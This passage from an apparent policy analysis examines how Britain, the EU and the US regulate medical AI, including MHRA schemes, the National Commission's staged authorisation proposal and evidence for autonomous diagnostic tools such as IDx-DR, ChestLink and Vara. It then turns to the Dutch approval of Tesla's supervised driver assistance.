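The MHRA's recent guidance on voice tools leaves some products outside device law, including software intended only to draft letters or suggest clinical codes "for a clinician to review", according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. If clinicians gradually stop reviewing the output, the reason for leaving the product unregulated weakens, but nobody has to tell the regulator.

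Without active guardrails, some products built on large language models also began to do things outside their intended purpose. The intended purpose is the manufacturer's statement of what a device is for, and regulators use it to classify the device. A note-taking tool that starts offering diagnoses has moved into a different regulatory category, even if its maker did not plan the change.

The Airlock team also looked at when a change in performance should trigger action. It found that a change can be statistically significant without being clinically important, and vice versa. In a national screening programme, a tiny fall in accuracy would show up clearly in the data even if it altered hardly anyone's treatment. In a small clinic, a fall that harmed patients might be too uncertain to detect. This affects what the MHRA calls predetermined change control plans, in which a manufacturer describes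 future updates and the tests each must pass. Poorly chosen thresholds in these plans could let harmful updates through or block useful ones.

Woodnewton, a research agency, evaluated phase 2 and found participants satisfied, although firms that the regulator had selected had some reason not to criticise it. Participants most consistently asked the MHRA to turn the findings into clearer guidance.

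The Department of Health and Social Care and the government's Regulatory Innovation Office backed phase 2. The department is funding phase 3, which concentrates on the monitoring of devices already in use in hospitals, for three years from April 2026. Applications opened on 6 October 2026, and the first group is due to be selected in November.

The MHRA's London sandbox is a separate scheme from the Airlock, and it carries more direct risk than an Airlock simulation because errors could reach patients. Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou report that up to ten manufacturers will put AI devices into live clinical use under the agency's oversight, to collect evidence on safety and effectiveness. The MHRA runs the sandbox with NHS England's London region and the city's health innovation networks, and planned to invite hospitals and manufacturers to express interest in July 2026.

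### The National Commission

The MHRA set up the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare in September 2025. Alastair Denniston, a hospital consultant, chaired it, and Henrietta Hughes, England's Patient Safety Commissioner, was his deputy. Members and contributors included American specialists and people from Google and Microsoft. The Commission was formally independent, but the MHRA hosted it and it was created to advise the MHRA. In *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026), the MHRA described the Commission's mission as making AI safe and effective for patients and creating a "globally competitive regulatory environment that attracts investment".

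The Commission published its report on 10 September 2026, after gathering evidence from more than 12,000 people. Its best-known proposal is staged authorisation, which it compared to the L-plates that learner drivers display in Britain. According to HTN, the early stage would involve healthcare providers that could show they were ready for AI, under extra restrictions to control the risk.

In *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), the MHRA wrote that this approach was meant to give British patients "world-first access to promising new models". A model that no other country has authorised comes with less evidence than one already in use abroad. Under staged authorisation, hospitals would collect some of the missing evidence from British patients. This need not lower the overall standard, because the restrictions would limit the number of people exposed and a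 regulator would monitor the product. But the standard would fall if supervision were weak, or if the MHRA found it hard to withdraw permission once hospitals depended on the product.

The Commission took a similar line on agentic systems, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. According to minutes seen by the *Health Service Journal* and summarised in Patient Safety Learning's *Judge advanced AI systems like doctors, says government review*, commissioners proposed that oversight should "mirror" the way the health service assesses its professionals. A system would have to demonstrate its ability over time before taking on more complex work, much as a junior doctor does. The comparison is limited because an update can change an AI system overnight, while a competent doctor usually remains competent from month to month.

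In public, the Commission's leaders put more weight on human control. Hughes said patients wanted AI that "supports rather than replaces clinicians". Denniston said people would accept it only if it was safe and humans oversaw it. The Commission has left room for autonomous systems, but it has not said how much human checking a successful developer could eventually remove. Because the Airlock found that such checks weaken over time anyway, the MHRA will need to settle this before it can write the conditions for a final stage.

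Other recommendations would make the rules stricter. The Commission wanted continuous monitoring of AI devices throughout their working life, a public way to look up safety information on each one, and stronger powers for the MHRA, including fines. It also noted that makers of many AI products place them in Class I, the lowest risk class, on their own declaration, so no outside body examines them before sale. The Commission thought some of these products might need more oversight than self-registration.

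On 6 October 2026 the government accepted all 44 recommendations. In *Government backs recommendations of NHS doctors-led AI Commission* (2026), the MHRA committed to publishing draft guidance by December 2026 on how manufacturers may change AI devices after approval. It will consult in 2027 on which AI products count as devices and how to classify them, and publish a full timetable by spring 2027. The government promised only to explore new pathways for staged authorisation, so the route described as "world-first access" does not yet exist.

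The ways into the British market stood as follows in early December 2026:

| Route | Who checks the product first | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UKCA mark | A British approved body, except for the lowest risk class | Open, but few manufacturers have switched to it |
| CE mark | An EU notified body, except for the lowest risk class | Open; the government plans to remove the end dates |
| International reliance | The Australian, Canadian or American regulator | In draft; may open in mid-2028 |
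| Staged authorisation | Not settled | The government is exploring it |

### Stricter duties after sale

While Britain was giving up its own checks before sale, it increased manufacturers' duties after sale. Since 16 June 2025, new regulations have required manufacturers to run a system for monitoring their devices, report serious incidents, correct faulty products already in use and write periodic safety reviews. Boyle and Chatzidimitriadou note that these duties also apply to companies entering the market through CE recognition or foreign approvals.

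This is a sensible division of labour for a regulator that cannot review everything. It works less well for harms that monitoring detects slowly. If software wrongly reassures a patient with early cancer, the mistake may be discovered only years later, or the manufacturer may never learn of it. Jennifer Dixon, who runs the Health Foundation, a health charity, thought the real test would be whether the NHS had the staff, skills and systems to monitor AI at the scale now needed.

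The new duties also make it harder to measure how British policy affects safety, because they may raise the number of incident reports by themselves.

The public seems to want the stricter half of this policy at least as much as the faster half. In spring 2026, the Health Foundation and the polling company Ipsos held workshops with 78 people in Cardiff, Milton Keynes and York. Participants put accuracy first and treated human oversight as a critical condition for using AI. They also wanted rules in proportion to the risk, which would allow quick approval of harmless products. The Commission's wider research, as HTN reports it, found that 73% of respondents disagreed that the current framework was enough to ensure safety and performance, and 61% thought the requirements for clinical evidence were insufficient. If the government lowered standards to attract AI companies, it would go against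 the results of its own consultation.

### Why Britain chose this policy

Britain is engaged in regulatory competition. The Commission's stated mission included attracting investment, and at its launch the MHRA's chief executive, Lawrence Tallon, spoke of Britain becoming "a global hub for health tech investment" (*New Commission to help accelerate NHS use of AI*). The government also wants Britain to be among the three fastest places in Europe for patients to get new medicines and medical technology by 2030. Meeting that target depends on what other countries do, but it covers the whole wait until a patient receives the product, and much of that wait has nothing to do with the regulator.

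None of these statements cites a rival's approval or rule change as the reason for a British one. Britain has no equivalent of the American legislators who stated their motive on record in the 1980s. Two other explanations also fit many of the British decisions better than a race does.

The simpler explanation is that Britain relies on other regulators' work because its market is too small to demand separate approval. This accounts almost completely for CE recognition. Manufacturers declined to get a separate British mark, and the government kept accepting the CE mark because it feared for supplies. It also explains why Britain accepts the CE mark although the EU does not accept the British one. A country racing to approve devices first would have wanted its own mark to succeed, because it cannot be first with products that the EU has already certified. Market size explains less about the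 Commission, since a regulator content to rely on others would not need a new route for AI models that nobody else has assessed.

A domestic motive might explain the Commission without any race. The NHS is short of staff time, and the government wants it to use AI heavily. A government that buys most of the country's healthcare could reasonably want useful products sooner, whatever France or the United States was doing. The October 2025 press release also advertises to companies a single health system that covers more than 65 million people and holds data on how products perform in real use. Those data might attract a developer even if Britain's evidence requirements were as strict as any other country's.

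The other explanation is that Britain competes on predictability. Industry groups that responded to the Commission's report asked for this most clearly. Steve Lee of the ABHI, which represents health technology companies, welcomed a "proportionate, predictable and lifecycle-based approach" that would keep Britain attractive to developers. Emma Lawrence of the BioIndustry Association wanted "clear, safe and predictable routes to market". Both wanted regulation in proportion to risk, which can mean less regulation, but neither called for weaker evidence. The MHRA chose these quotations for a press release, so they are not a fair sample of what companies say in private. However, the Airlock's participants also asked for clearer guidance in an outside evaluation.

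Britain's device rules needed to become much more predictable, which is compatible with high standards. A company that planned in 2021 for a separate British mark would have worked towards a series of deadlines, then learned in 2026 that the work had been unnecessary. In *Indefinite recognition of CE-marked devices*, Elaine Gemmell, a regulatory specialist at the Scottish health innovation body InnoScot Health, thought permanent recognition would end the uncertainty and put Britain on a "much more competitive footing". In her account, Britain would compete by asking for fewer duplicate checks, which does patients little harm if the EU's checks are sound.

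Britain's small market and a wish for predictable rules explain most of what it has done so far. The idea that it is racing to authorise autonomous AI first fits its promises about AI better than it fits any rule in force. Accepting software with US 510(k) clearance is a partial exception, because it opens a shortcut that the MHRA had earlier closed. Staged authorisation could become a stronger exception. Comparing the evidence that the MHRA requires for the first stage with what a notified body requires for a CE mark on the same product would help show whether it has.

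### OpenEvidence

One company's withdrawal provides limited evidence on whether firms respond to British policy. OpenEvidence, an American company whose app answers doctors' questions from the medical literature and supports clinical decisions, withdrew from Britain and the EU in late April 2026, according to Telecare Aware's *OpenEvidence app access terminated in the UK and EU*. In its notice, which HLRNet's *OpenEvidence* (2026) reproduces, the company blamed "mounting regulatory uncertainty" over the treatment of AI systems in both places and mentioned the EU's AI Act among other rules.

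OpenEvidence did withdraw and gave regulation as its reason, but that doesn't establish that regulation was the main reason. A company may blame the rules because it hopes to change them, and OpenEvidence's notice also encouraged users to make their voices heard. The only law the notice names is the AI Act, which does not apply in Great Britain. Telecare Aware thought British guidance had been moving in a similar direction and that the company had drawn its own conclusion.

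OpenEvidence complained that the rules were uncertain, not that they were too strict. This fits the timing of its departure, two weeks after the consultation on CE marks closed, when the Commission was still working on its recommendations and nobody outside it could know how Britain would treat such software. The company may also have thought Britain too small to be worth serving without the EU. Either way, it gave up its British users along with its European ones, so it did not treat Britain as a more relaxed alternative to the EU.

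## The first medical AI systems allowed to decide without a clinician

Britain is still exploring staged authorisation, but several medical AI products already have permission to make some decisions without a clinician checking them. Companies obtained most of these permissions in the EU through the CE mark, which Great Britain also accepts. EU law sorts devices into Classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. The United States has its own Classes I to III, which do not exactly match the EU's.

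| Product | Authorised | Risk class | What the software decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDx-DR | EU, May 2013; US, April 2018 | IIa (EU), II (US) | Whether an adult with diabetes should see an eye specialist |
| ChestLink | EU, 2022 | IIb | That a chest X-ray is normal |
| DERM | EU, 2025 | III | That a patient does not have skin cancer |
| Flok Health | EU, October 2025 | IIa | How to diagnose and treat back pain, and when to discharge the patient |
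| Vara | EU, September 2026 | IIb | That a screening mammogram is clearly normal |

The FDA authorised IDx-DR in the United States, and notified bodies certified the products in Europe. Most permissions are narrow. ChestLink, DERM and Vara act alone only when they find no sign of disease, and a human examines the other cases. Flok Health's software goes further because it also treats people. When such systems go wrong, they usually miss a disease.

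Other systems have followed, mostly for eye disease. The FDA cleared EyeArt, a rival to IDx-DR, in 2020, according to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*. *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026) tested another, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients. In June 2026 the American company UpDoc announced FDA clearance for what it called the first medical software to use language models that talk to patients. But the law firm McGuireWoods describes UpDoc's product as a platform through which clinicians deploy AI agents, so the agents may not be autonomous. AI prescribing in Utah takes place under a state regulatory sandbox.

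Asian developers have also used the European route. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Medical Devices for Diabetic Retinopathy Screening in the European Union* (Grzybowski and Jin, 2026) reviewed 13 CE-marked systems that screen for diabetic eye disease with little or no human help, including SELENA+ from Singapore, Remidio's Medios AI from India and Airdoc's software from China. China's regulator approved Airdoc's software in 2020, but as an aid to doctors.

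### IDx-DR

Diabetes can damage the blood vessels of the retina, a condition called diabetic retinopathy. It can cause blindness, but early treatment usually prevents this. Fewer than half of Americans with diabetes have their eyes examined as often as doctors recommend. IDx-DR, made by the Iowa company IDx, lets a family doctor's practice do the screening. A staff member takes two photographs of each eye, and the software either refers the patient to a specialist or recommends another test in 12 months.

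In *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018) enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no known retinopathy at ten American primary care sites. The staff operating the system had never photographed an eye and received four hours' training. Professional photographers then took more detailed images of the same patients. Expert readers in Wisconsin graded these images without knowing the software's results, and their grades were treated as the correct diagnosis.

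Complete results were available for 819 people, of whom 198 had more than mild retinopathy. The software identified 173 of these, a sensitivity of 87.2% after statistical adjustment. It correctly cleared 556 of the other 621, an adjusted specificity of 90.7%. Both figures exceeded the targets IDx had discussed with the FDA beforehand, which were 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity.

Sensitivity only narrowly exceeded the target. The confidence interval ran from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could be below the target, and the formal test was only of whether it was above 75%. Forty participants had no usable expert grade. If the experts had contradicted the software on all of them, sensitivity would have been 80.7%.

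The software did catch all 16 patients with the most advanced retinopathy. In earlier studies, ophthalmologists examining eyes directly caught 33% to 73% of cases judged by the same grading scale, although those studies involved different patients. IDx, which Abràmoff founded, paid for the trial, but an outside contractor locked the software and kept the results from the company until the trial ended.

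The FDA received the application in January 2018 and decided within 89 days. It had already given IDx-DR "Breakthrough Device" status, which brings a faster review (University of Iowa, 2018). According to the FDA's decision summary, reproduced by the consultancy Innolitics, the software may be used with only one model of camera and only in adults without a previous diagnosis of retinopathy. The summary also includes a warning that the software does not check for glaucoma and a protocol for deciding which software changes need a new FDA review.

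Europe had allowed the product to be sold five years earlier. According to IDx's *Fully Automated Diagnostic Device Receives CE Certification* (2013), the CE mark allowed the company to sell it in 31 countries. At the time, Abràmoff described the product as replacing a specialist's annual eye exam with "software-based triage". Results from a validation study of 627 patients came out two years after the CE mark. AOP's *DR screening software performs well in clinical tests* (2015) reported that the software had a sensitivity of 87% and a specificity of 89%, and called it ready to progress to clinical use.

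The product changed between these dates, so they are not a direct comparison of a fast regulator and a slow one. IDx described the 2013 version as a series of image filters, while the version the FDA authorised relied mostly on neural networks. American patients therefore waited five years for a different and probably better product.

The trial in clinics was also a better test of the software. A nearly identical version had reached a sensitivity of 97% on a laboratory image set, about ten points higher than in the clinics. Abràmoff and colleagues attribute the gap partly to less skilled photographers and partly to the more detailed images that the Wisconsin readers used, which revealed disease that the software could not detect. IDx was already talking to the FDA in 2013, and nothing in the FDA's summary suggests that the agency hurried because Europe had gone first.

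### Companies choose and pay their certifier

In Europe, IDx needed a certificate from only one notified body. It could hire one in any EU country, provided the body covered its type of device. The body's home government designates and supervises it but does not review the product, so the competition for this business is between notified bodies, not national regulators. The body's home country would bear only a small share of any harm from the device, because most of the patients live elsewhere.

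A breast implant scandal raised doubts about how well certifiers checked devices. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled its implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel it had declared. The German certifier TÜV Rheinland had approved the company's quality system. PIP knew about the certifier's visits in advance and hid the industrial silicone before them. Hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants by the time the French regulator stopped sales in 2010. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice held that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine a company's business records.

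PIP's fraud could have deceived even a certifier that had no competitors. An undercover investigation in 2012 is more relevant to competition. Reporters from the BMJ and the Daily Telegraph posed as the makers of a metal hip implant that resembled one already recalled for harming patients. They found certifiers willing to help, and the fictitious hip came close to getting a CE mark. The reporters chose which certifiers to approach, so the investigation cannot show how common such leniency was.

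The EU adopted stricter rules in 2017, which took effect for most devices in May 2021. Experts from several countries now help assess each certifier, or notified body, and certifiers must visit manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. A manufacturer may not apply to two certifiers at once for the same review, and it must disclose earlier refusals and withdrawn applications. These last two rules make it harder to shop for a lenient certifier.

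The new rules also raised the risk class of much medical software. Software that informs diagnosis now normally belongs in Class IIa or higher, so a notified body has to review it. In July 2021, NICE's *AI technologies for detecting diabetic retinopathy* (2021) listed two eye-screening tools in Class IIa and a third, RetinaLyze, in Class I, based on its maker's own declaration.

Stricter checks lengthened the queues for certification. When the new rules took effect, only about twenty notified bodies had qualified under them. By October 2022 notified bodies had received 8,120 applications and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the European Commission, and a review commonly took 13 to 18 months. In 2023 the EU gave many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get a new certificate. A certifier with a long queue has little reason to attract customers by being lenient, so the shortage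 probably reduced the pressure to lower standards, while it delayed patients' access to new devices.

### The evidence for ChestLink, DERM and Flok Health

Notified bodies publish much less about the reasons for their decisions than the FDA does, so outsiders have to judge most certified products from published studies and company statements.

ChestLink, from the Lithuanian company Oxipit, writes the reports for chest X-rays that show no abnormality and leaves the others to a radiologist. According to Oxipit's *First autonomous AI medical imaging application*, the company first audits a hospital's past X-rays. Its staff and the hospital's radiologists then check the software's reports before it works alone. This process resembles staged authorisation, except that no regulator decides when the software may move to the next stage. Oxipit says that ChestLink processed more than 500,000 X-rays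 in supervised pilots without a clinically relevant error.

The Finnish study that bears on the claim is only partly independent, since one of its authors worked for Oxipit. Keski-Filppula, Nikki and colleagues (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence to detect chest X-rays with no significant findings*, ran the software on 9,579 past X-rays from primary care in the city of Oulu. It correctly cleared 1,692 of the 4,644 normal ones, or 36.4%. The team reported nine misses, none of them critical, and a sensitivity of 99.8%.

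That sensitivity depends on the definition of a miss. The original radiologists had reported something abnormal in 156 of the X-rays that the software cleared. Two radiologists looked at these again and judged 147 of the findings insignificant, such as healed rib fractures. Measured against the original reports, sensitivity would have been about 97%. The reviewers' judgement is reasonable for primary care, where doctors want to know about treatable disease, but they reviewed only X-rays on which the software and the original report disagreed.

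A Danish group tested ChestLink on 1,529 patients (Morton, 2023, *AI autonomous reporting could improve workflows*). Its sensitivity for any abnormality was above 99%, against 72.3% for radiologists' ordinary reports (*Autonomous Chest Radiograph Reporting Using AI*, 2023). ChestLink cleared 28% of the normal X-rays, or 7.8% of all X-rays. It therefore seems cautious, and it saves hospitals less work than the word "autonomous" might suggest.

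DERM, from the British company Skin Analytics, assesses skin lesions and can clear a patient without a doctor's review. Skin Analytics' *DERM makes medical history* reports that it is 99.8% accurate in ruling out cancer, compared with 98.9% for dermatologists. If this figure is the share of all-clears that prove correct, it depends heavily on how many patients have cancer. Among 1,000 patients of whom 50 have cancer, software that cleared everyone would be right 95% of the time. The company says DERM has assessed more than 110,000 British cases, which shows wide use, but the accuracy figure also depends on how carefully cleared patients were followed up.

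DERM is in Class III, which covers software whose errors could cause death or irreversible harm. Vara's software also gives people results showing no sign of cancer, but it is in Class IIb. The difference may be justified, because Vara's software screens women without symptoms while DERM assesses lesions that have already caused concern. But the manufacturer proposes its product's class and the notified body checks it, so a lenient notified body could accept a class that is too low.

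Flok Health, another British company, runs a physiotherapy clinic by video. Digital Health's *AI physiotherapist approved to make autonomous decisions* (2025) reports that the software assesses patients with back pain, prescribes treatment and discharges them, while people with complex symptoms see a member of the clinical team. In a twelve-week pilot, an NHS trust in Cambridgeshire more than halved its waiting list for back pain. This is a measure of capacity, but safety depends on how reliably the software recognises the few patients whose pain comes from cancer or a compressed spinal nerve.

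### Vara and the PRAIM study

Vara, a Berlin company, says about 97% of screening mammograms are normal. In European screening programmes, two radiologists usually read each one. Vara's CE certificate allows its software to report the clearly normal examinations without a radiologist, while at least one radiologist reads each of the others. The certificate covers only organised screening, so a woman who has found a lump still sees a doctor. Vara has not named the notified body that issued the certificate, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world's first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

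Vara presents the PRAIM study as the basis for its certificate. The study (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*) followed 463,094 women at 12 German sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Vara funded the study, according to MedTech Dive, and Bunk is the company's chief technology officer.

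In PRAIM, the software tagged examinations it classified as clearly normal and had a "safety net" for those it classified as highly suspicious. If a radiologist judged a highly suspicious examination normal, an alert showed the suspicious area and prompted the radiologist to look again. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer. The AI group was the 260,739 women for whom at least one of the two radiologists had used it, and the other women were the control group.

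After adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 5.7 in the control group, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They recalled slightly fewer women in the AI group for further tests. The raw detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0. Some radiologists had used the AI viewer mainly for examinations it had already tagged normal and read the difficult ones in their usual software, which left more cancers in the control group. Eisemann and colleagues replaced their original analysis to correct for this. Several alternative methods supported the correction, but it accounts for more than half of the adjusted difference in detection.

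PRAIM tested radiologists working with AI, and two radiologists still read every examination. The Next Web rightly objects that the certificate covers a different use from the one PRAIM tested. Eisemann and colleagues later simulated autonomous use by treating every examination tagged normal as cleared. Radiologists would have had 56.7% less to read and would have recalled 15% fewer women, and the detection rate would still have been 16.7% higher than the control group's.

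That simulated gain came from the safety net, not from leaving examinations unread. In the AI group, alerts led radiologists to 204 cancers they would otherwise have missed. Radiologists also found 20 cancers in examinations that the software had tagged normal, which an autonomous system would have missed. A screening programme could find both sets of cancers by using the safety net and having humans read every examination. The benefit of autonomy is the time it saves, but on these figures it would miss about one cancer for every 7,700 unread examinations.

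The true number of missed cancers may be higher. In the control group, where radiologists did not see the software's tags, they found a cancer in about one of every 4,300 examinations it had tagged normal. Radiologists who see a "normal" tag may look less carefully, although the examinations in the two groups also differed. Both the software and the radiologists may also have missed some cancers, which Eisemann and colleagues expected to learn about only after two or three years of follow-up.

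Vara has built a monitoring system, ATMON, which tracks changes in equipment, cancer detection and recall at each site. If the figures go outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists. Vara presents ATMON as the human oversight that the EU's AI Act will require for such devices. The EU has deferred that requirement to August 2028. ATMON could detect a faulty scanner quickly, but a cancer in a mammogram that no radiologist has read normally appears in the data only when the woman develops symptoms or attends her next screening.

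Radiologists could shorten that delay by reading a random sample of the examinations that the software clears. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) suggest this for chest X-rays in *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, because once radiologists stop writing reports, hospitals can no longer compare them with the software's.

### What it means to be first

In an announcement reprinted by Drug Discovery and Development, the FDA called IDx-DR the first device it had authorised to give a screening decision without a clinician's interpretation. In Europe, the claims to be first come from companies. Oxipit called ChestLink the first approved medical imaging AI to make diagnoses autonomously, although IDx-DR had its CE mark nine years earlier. ChestLink's certificate, as quoted in Oxipit's *What is 'autonomous reporting' in medical imaging?*, describes a "standalone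 computer assisted diagnostic medical device".

Later companies claimed narrower firsts, for skin cancer, for breast screening and for complete care in Europe. Each new organ or task allows another "world first", so a growing number of such claims is poor evidence that regulators are racing. A certifier that wanted to attract customers by being first would also have reason to publicise its role, but Vara's certifier remains unnamed.

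The companies' choices are better evidence. IDx, an American company, got its first authorisation in Europe. Flok Health and Skin Analytics, both British, announced European certificates. These two had reason to seek them even if European and British certifiers were equally strict, because a European certificate let them sell in both markets.

A certificate doesn't oblige health services to use a product, and national rules can still prevent them from using it. Nash and colleagues explain that British radiation rules require a human to sign off the report on each X-ray, so hospitals cannot lawfully let ChestLink report alone, despite its CE mark. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported autonomous AI. Oxipit (2025) announced Norway's first pilot of ChestLink three years after certification. Germany's binding national screening guideline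 provides for two radiologists to read each mammogram, so Vara's certificate does not by itself change practice in its home market.

Someone must also pay for these systems. American clinics had no standard billing code for autonomous eye screening until 2021, three years after the FDA authorised IDx-DR. In Europe, each country's health system decides what it will pay for. Payers have reason to ask for more evidence than regulators required. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, found that only three AI devices cleared by the FDA had been tested for effects on outcomes such as deaths or hospital readmissions.

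Clinics also need to know who is responsible for a mistake. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the maker of IDx-DR accepts contractual liability for the system's results, an arrangement the paper calls exceptional. It also reports that, by the company's count, more than 1,000 clinics use the system. According to Nash and colleagues, Britain has no established framework for deciding whether the manufacturer or the hospital is accountable for an autonomous system's error.

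## Tesla's driver assistance in Europe and the Dutch approval

When Tesla's driver assistance makes a mistake on a European road, the driver is clearly responsible. Tesla sold the system as Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, and recently renamed it Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe. It can steer, brake and accelerate on city streets and motorways, but the driver must watch the road throughout and take over immediately if it errs. It is therefore not autonomous AI, unlike a driverless taxi. It is still a good case for studying races between regulators, because one national authority after another has had to decide on the same product.

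The authorities also disagree about how well a driver can do this job. Finland's transport agency, Traficom (2026), said the system manages risk primarily through the driver's monitoring and intervention. But it worried that drivers with their hands off the steering wheel must first take hold of it, possibly while the system is turning it.

### From one national approval to the whole EU

American carmakers certify their own vehicles, and the regulator checks afterwards. In the EU, a carmaker needs type approval before it sells a car or component. It applies to the vehicle authority of one member state, and an ordinary approval from any such authority is valid throughout the EU. Tesla has a factory near Berlin, but it applied for approval of Full Self-Driving (FSD) to the Dutch authority, the RDW, which issues about 50,000 type approvals a year. Carmakers choose an authority much as drug companies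 once chose a reference agency, and they too pay for their reviews.

The European Commission supervises the national authorities fairly lightly. Under the vehicle regulation, in the version published by the European Union (2024), it normally assesses each authority once every five years. It checks a random sample of approvals and spends at most three days on site. It can also test approved vehicles itself.

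FSD could not take the ordinary route because parts of it conflict with existing rules. According to Traficom, those rules allow hands-free driving only on motorways. FSD may also follow the speed of other traffic when it is unsure of the limit. Article 39 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2018/858* (2018) offers an exemption for new technology, which Ford had already used for hands-free motorway driving. It works in four steps:

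1. The manufacturer explains which rules its technology cannot meet and presents test results proving that it is at least as safe as those rules require.
2. The national authority may grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country, and must send the file to the Commission and the other member states.
3. Any other state may recognise the provisional approval on its own territory by notifying the first authority in writing.
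4. The member states vote in a committee, the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles, on approval for the whole EU. A yes needs at least 15 of the 27 states, representing at least 65% of the EU's population.

An EU-wide approval lasts at least 36 months. The Commission must then adapt the general rules to the technology, which Traficom expects to take about two years, after which every manufacturer could use it. The vote on Tesla is therefore partly a vote on the future European standard for hands-free driving in towns. If the Commission refuses, the provisional approval ends six months later, and the other countries' recognitions lapse with it. The approval and recognitions remain in force until the Commission decides, so a delay does not affect Tesla in countries that have already accepted the system.

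During the provisional stage, any crashes that a poor Dutch review failed to prevent would happen on Dutch roads. After an EU-wide approval, most would happen in other EU countries, since the Netherlands has about 4% of the EU's population.

### The Dutch review

The RDW and Tesla ran a joint testing programme for about 18 months. The RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* reports more than 1,000 RDW test runs and more than 3,000 hours of testing on tracks and public roads, including in busy cities and extreme weather. The RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with FSD, and compared test cars that had the system with recent Teslas that did not. Its data specialists checked how Tesla had collected the figures and reviewed the company's statistical analysis.

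The RDW granted provisional approval on 10 April 2026. It also told Tesla to report on the system monthly rather than yearly for the time being.

The RDW said in its June explanation that nearly 40,000 Teslas with FSD had driven about 24 million kilometres in the Netherlands "without any relevant incidents". It does not define a relevant incident or make clear whether the system was switched on the whole time. The distance is also short for judging safety. Dutch traffic causes roughly five deaths per billion kilometres, so one would expect about 0.12 deaths in 24 million kilometres of ordinary driving. Ten uneventful weeks make it unlikely that the system is disastrous, but they cannot show whether driving with it is somewhat safer or more dangerous than driving without it.

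When the RDW issued the approval, it wrote that strict monitoring of the driver made FSD "safer than other driver assistance systems". In June it claimed only that FSD was "at least as safe". The later wording is closer to the legal test, which requires equivalence, but both statements compare FSD with other driver assistance systems, not with unassisted driving.

The RDW also insists that the American and European versions of FSD are not comparable. If so, both crashes in the United States and Tesla's American safety statistics are weak evidence about the safety of the European version. *Tesla gave European regulators misleading self-driving safety data* (Stan, 2026) reports that Tesla gave such statistics to regulators in Sweden and the Netherlands, and that researchers call them misleading. The RDW says it did not rely on them.

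### Objections to the review

The RDW has published how much it tested but not what the tests found. In *Pressured by Tesla, European Regulators Keep 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data Secret*, Kirkham and Mannes (2026) report that the RDW has not explained how it measured performance or safety. The RDW told them that releasing the details would violate Tesla's commercial secrets. Emails they obtained through a public-records request show that Tesla had been pressing for confidentiality since late 2024. Experts in European vehicle law told them that the RDW was withholding far too much under the guise of trade secrets. The RDW says that manufacturers share commercially sensitive information during type approval and that it is as transparent as the law permits.

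The infrastructure minister explained the approval to the Dutch House of Representatives on 16 June. The RDW published its totals of hours and test runs as a follow-up, so the debate led to some disclosure.

The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC), a Brussels group that campaigns for safer roads, has been the most persistent critic. It wrote to the RDW six days after the approval. *Questions on RDW's Approval of Tesla FSD Supervised* (ETSC, 2026) objected that the system appeared to go beyond even the forthcoming update to the UN rules on driver assistance. It also questioned the RDW's statement that using the system correctly contributes positively to road safety. ETSC's main worry is that drivers will not use it correctly, because they will come to rely on it and stop supervising it properly. In June ETSC asked ministers not to recognise the approval until someone other than Tesla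 had publicly answered its questions and there was meaningful evidence from Dutch roads.

ETSC's *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) also criticises the procedure, warning that an unelected committee meeting behind closed doors could allow hands-off driving in cities based on one national approval. Europe also has no Europe-wide crash investigator, so a fault that causes a few crashes in each of several countries might take longer to notice.

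Reuters then obtained hundreds of pages of emails between Tesla and seven European regulators. Its investigation, reprinted in Claims Journal as *Tesla Is Browbeating The EU to OK Its Full Self-Driving Tech* (2026), found that Tesla had repeatedly tried to make the Dutch review less intensive, with some success. *Tesla leaned on Dutch regulator to ease its FSD review, emails show* (Lambert, 2026) describes several of the exchanges. In November 2024 a Tesla employee told the RDW that the company's leadership would "measure the goodwill" of the regulator by whether tests began that month. In April 2025 Tesla objected to a €365,000 bill for five months' work and said it would not pay until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the RDW might reduce its effort.

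Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector travelling to witness the tests. The RDW offered to watch some of them remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its over-the-air software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to go too deeply into technical details. Five experts on automated vehicle regulation read the exchanges for Reuters and raised concerns about the RDW's impartiality. The RDW said that it assesses all manufacturers objectively and independently, and that contact with them is a routine part of its work.

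The emails are good evidence that Tesla pushed the RDW and that the RDW gave way on cost and some methods, but weaker evidence that it approved a system it would otherwise have rejected. Tesla had publicly asked its customers to thank the RDW for a decision planned for February 2026, and the RDW asked them to stop writing because their messages would not affect the schedule. The approval came two months after the planned date. Without the test results, outsiders cannot tell whether a more demanding review would have reached a different conclusion.

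### The states that followed

Twelve member states allowed the system by late November 2026, including the Netherlands.

| When (2026) | Country | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 April | Netherlands | Provisional approval |
| By late May | Lithuania, then Estonia | Recognition |
| 10 June | Belgium, Denmark | Recognition |
| Between June and November | Czech Republic, Slovenia, Croatia, Slovakia, Latvia, Finland | Recognition |
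| November | Italy | Recognition |

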